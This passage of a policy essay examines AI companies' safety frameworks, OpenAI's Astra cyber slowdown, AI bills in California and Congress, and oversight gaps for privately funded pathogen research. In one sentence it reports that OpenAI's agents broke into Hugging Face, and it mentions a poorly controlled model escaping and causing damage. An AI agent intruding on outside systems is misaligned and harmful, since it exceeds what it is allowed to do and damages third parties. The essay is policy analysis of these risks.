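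They also wanted Anthropic to make more promises that would put it at little disadvantage even if rivals made none. It could have guaranteed a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability.

They also fear that other companies will imitate Anthropic. Eleven companies adopted frameworks after Anthropic did, and many copied its approach. If a company known for caution calls its old promises unrealistic, the others can abandon theirs with less embarrassment. Karnofsky thinks little would be lost, because he doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. So far there is no clear sign that companies are rushing to weaken their commitments. Google's revision in April 2026, two months after Anthropic's, recommended stronger security.

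The change may have reduced Anthropic's credibility, which would make cooperation between companies harder. A critic replying to Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. A company deciding whether to match a competitor's safeguards has to believe that the competitor will keep them. Companies can't easily give each other that assurance when they can revise their own promises, which is another argument for putting the promises into law.

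### Clauses about rivals' safeguards

OpenAI, like Anthropic, made its safeguards depend on its competitors. When it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that it "may adjust" its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. Google DeepMind similarly warned in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

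The argument for these clauses is reasonable when the danger is deliberate misuse. If a would-be attacker can freely use B's model, strict safeguards on an equally capable model from A will prevent few attacks and mostly inconvenience A's customers. The argument is much weaker for accidents. If each poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping and causing serious damage, a second one nearly doubles the total risk.

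The clauses also let the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI's fourth condition limits this by ruling out simply copying a careless rival. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold, and it would have to judge a competitor's safeguards largely from the outside. Karnofsky says it is very hard for Anthropic to know how well its competitors have protected their models, or even what their unreleased models can do.

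Under these clauses, a company could openly give its model the high label and then reduce the safeguards attached to it, without labeling anything falsely. That would make honest classification less burdensome, but it would also make the label less useful to the public.

### OpenAI's slowdown over Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI accepted its most burdensome label without waiting for its competitors. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns* (Paganini, 2026) describes this as the first time an AI company had publicly announced slowing a model's development over cybersecurity.

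OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the company's safeguards. It estimates that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model the company had labeled that way. During testing, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack.

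This is evidence against the view that competition always prevents honest classification, and it came six months after Karnofsky doubted that any company would slow down significantly because of its own policy. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and a low label followed by a second incident could have been ruinous. OpenAI also attributes a two-week pause in some of its training to that incident, not to Astra's label.

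The delay was also short. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, three weeks after its first announcement about Astra, and said on September 1 that it planned to release the model soon. For a model that earned $1 billion a year, a two-week delay would postpone about $38 million in revenue, while a two-year delay would postpone $2 billion and might let competitors take the market. Anthropic feared a pause that could last years. The two cases are therefore compatible, because a company may accept a label that delays it by weeks and still resist one that would leave it unable to compete.

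OpenAI may also change the rules it followed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models are approaching or reaching thresholds mostly set in 2023. OpenAI describes the rewrite as part of tightening its standards. Outsiders will be able to check whether a future model with Astra's abilities would face the same requirements.

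### OpenAI's request for a stronger California law

Three days after describing its new monitoring, OpenAI asked California to require similar measures of its competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wants Senate Bill 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents during model training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill a year earlier.

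Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI can afford the extra staff and technology more easily than a new competitor can. In 2025 OpenAI had warned Governor Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura also thinks the protections may be necessary, and doesn't see this as contradicting his point about the moat.

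A company might make this request even if it cared only about profit. In the payoff table, once A has taken the high label alone, a law that makes B do the same saves A $70 million. But a self-interested motive doesn't make the law bad. Lawmakers should ask whether it reduces a real hazard and whether it burdens companies that pose none.

On the second point, the charge is fairly weak as long as the law's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It would be stronger if California extended the new duties to smaller companies. Part of the cost of monitoring rises with the amount of computing a company does, so a small company would pay less for it, but the engineering work needed to set up a secure system is harder to scale down.

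OpenAI's proposal would leave developers to classify their own models, but it could still help. If every large developer must pay for monitoring, whatever label it chooses, the monitoring gives none of them a reason to choose the low label. The same is true of a review that every model must undergo.

The sequence also supports Karnofsky's observation that policymakers are much more willing to require what companies already do than what nobody has tried. If he is right, a company that acts first can reduce its disadvantage later by showing that a common rule is practical, but it takes the risk that the rule never comes.

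### Federal bills and state laws

A national law could bind all American developers at once, but it could also replace stronger state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have preempted, or blocked, state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A common rule would put competitors on an equal footing even if its safeguards were weak, so uniformity alone doesn't improve safety.

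The two representatives and four colleagues introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. According to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. It would also set a single national standard for transparency, auditing and catastrophic-risk reporting. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions. Mandatory audits would raise q, the chance of being caught, for all large American developers, so an honest company would have less reason to fear that its rivals were cheating.

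Congress has not passed it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by September 17, but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the change in control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

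A national law still leaves foreign competitors outside its reach, though a country or bloc can regulate some of them by controlling access to its market. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell models in the EU wherever they are based, so a foreign developer can't win European customers by ignoring it. But the developer could skip Europe and compete elsewhere, or use its most dangerous model only internally in its own country. Governments would need an international agreement to cover those cases.

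### Pathogen research outside federal funding

In pathogen research, the US government can impose burdensome rules without a new law because it funds so much of the work. It has much less power over work that others fund. The table summarizes the US government's July 2026 policy.

| Research | Treatment of dangerous gain-of-function work |
|---|---|
| Federally funded, in the United States | Banned; work that might qualify needs independent review |
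| Funded by others, at an institution that receives federal life-science money | Allowed, but the institution must look for it and report it every year |
| At an American institution without federal money | Allowed; the government "strongly" encourages equivalent oversight |
| Federally funded, abroad | Banned, as is any life-science research involving countries or entities of concern; other work abroad depends on the risk and local oversight |
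| Funded by others, abroad | Outside the policy, though the government encourages all countries to stop |

The government can set conditions for its own grants, but it needs authority from Congress to forbid private research. The policy states that "additional statutory action is required" to stop dangerous gain-of-function work at all American institutions, and it leaves the options to a working group of federal agencies. For now, a private laboratory that ignores the government's advice risks only its eligibility for future grants and contracts. Congress has already regulated private laboratories in one area. The select agent rules apply to anyone who possesses a listed germ or toxin, regardless of who funds the work.

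Unlike competition in AI, outside funding gives researchers less reason to lie about how dangerous their work is. A virologist who can replace a $2 million federal grant with foundation money loses little by admitting that her project is dangerous, but the admission doesn't stop her from running the experiment.

Researchers have done contentious work with nonfederal money before. In 2022, scientists at Boston University combined the original COVID-19 virus with the spike protein of the Omicron variant, and the hybrid killed 8 of 10 infected mice. NIH asked why the university had not consulted it first. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself, although federal grants had helped develop some of the tools. Under the 2026 policy, the university would have to report such a project if it met the definition, but could still go ahead.

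In another case, both the money and the laboratory were outside the federal system. *Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments* (2018) describes how Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans rebuilt a relative of smallpox that many scientists believe is extinct. Tonix, an American drug company, paid for the work, which was done in Canada. Recreating an extinct agent is now one of the seven results on the American list, but a condition on federal grants would not have stopped this project. Evans already worked in Canada, and nobody has shown that Tonix chose the country to avoid American rules.

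These cases show that the gap exists, but not that tighter federal rules cause work to move into it. There is little public evidence on how many scientists find private money or move their work abroad after a grant is refused or suspended. High-containment laboratories are scarce and expensive, which probably limits such moves.

A government that cuts off foreign laboratories can also lose access to information. When NIH funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, it could demand the records. The institute failed to provide its laboratory notebooks, and in 2023 the US health department barred it from federal funding for ten years. The ban removed the leverage that funding had given NIH, though that leverage had been weak in practice.

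### What would settle the question

For AI, an outside evaluator could give the same cybersecurity tests to Astra and its closest rivals, then compare the safeguards each company applied. The label names matter less because companies define their thresholds differently. If a rival's model did as well as Astra but had much weaker safeguards, and OpenAI then relaxed its own, that would be strong evidence for the competition argument. The argument would look much weaker if OpenAI kept its safeguards for a year while losing customers to that rival.

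A label that requires a delay of many months would be a harder test. No frontier company has yet accepted such a label while a competitor with a comparable model went ahead without delay. Researchers could also compare what companies do before and after a law imposes the same safeguards on all of them. If companies report dangerous abilities more readily once their rivals face the same requirements, competition was probably discouraging them from reporting.

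For pathogens, researchers could track the roughly 40 projects that NIH suspended in 2025. Scientific papers usually name their funders and laboratories, so researchers could search them over the next several years to see how many of these experiments continued with private money or in another country. If the government published the totals from universities' yearly reports, researchers could also count hazardous work done without federal funding. Those reports would not cover companies that take no federal money, and only a new law could require them to report.
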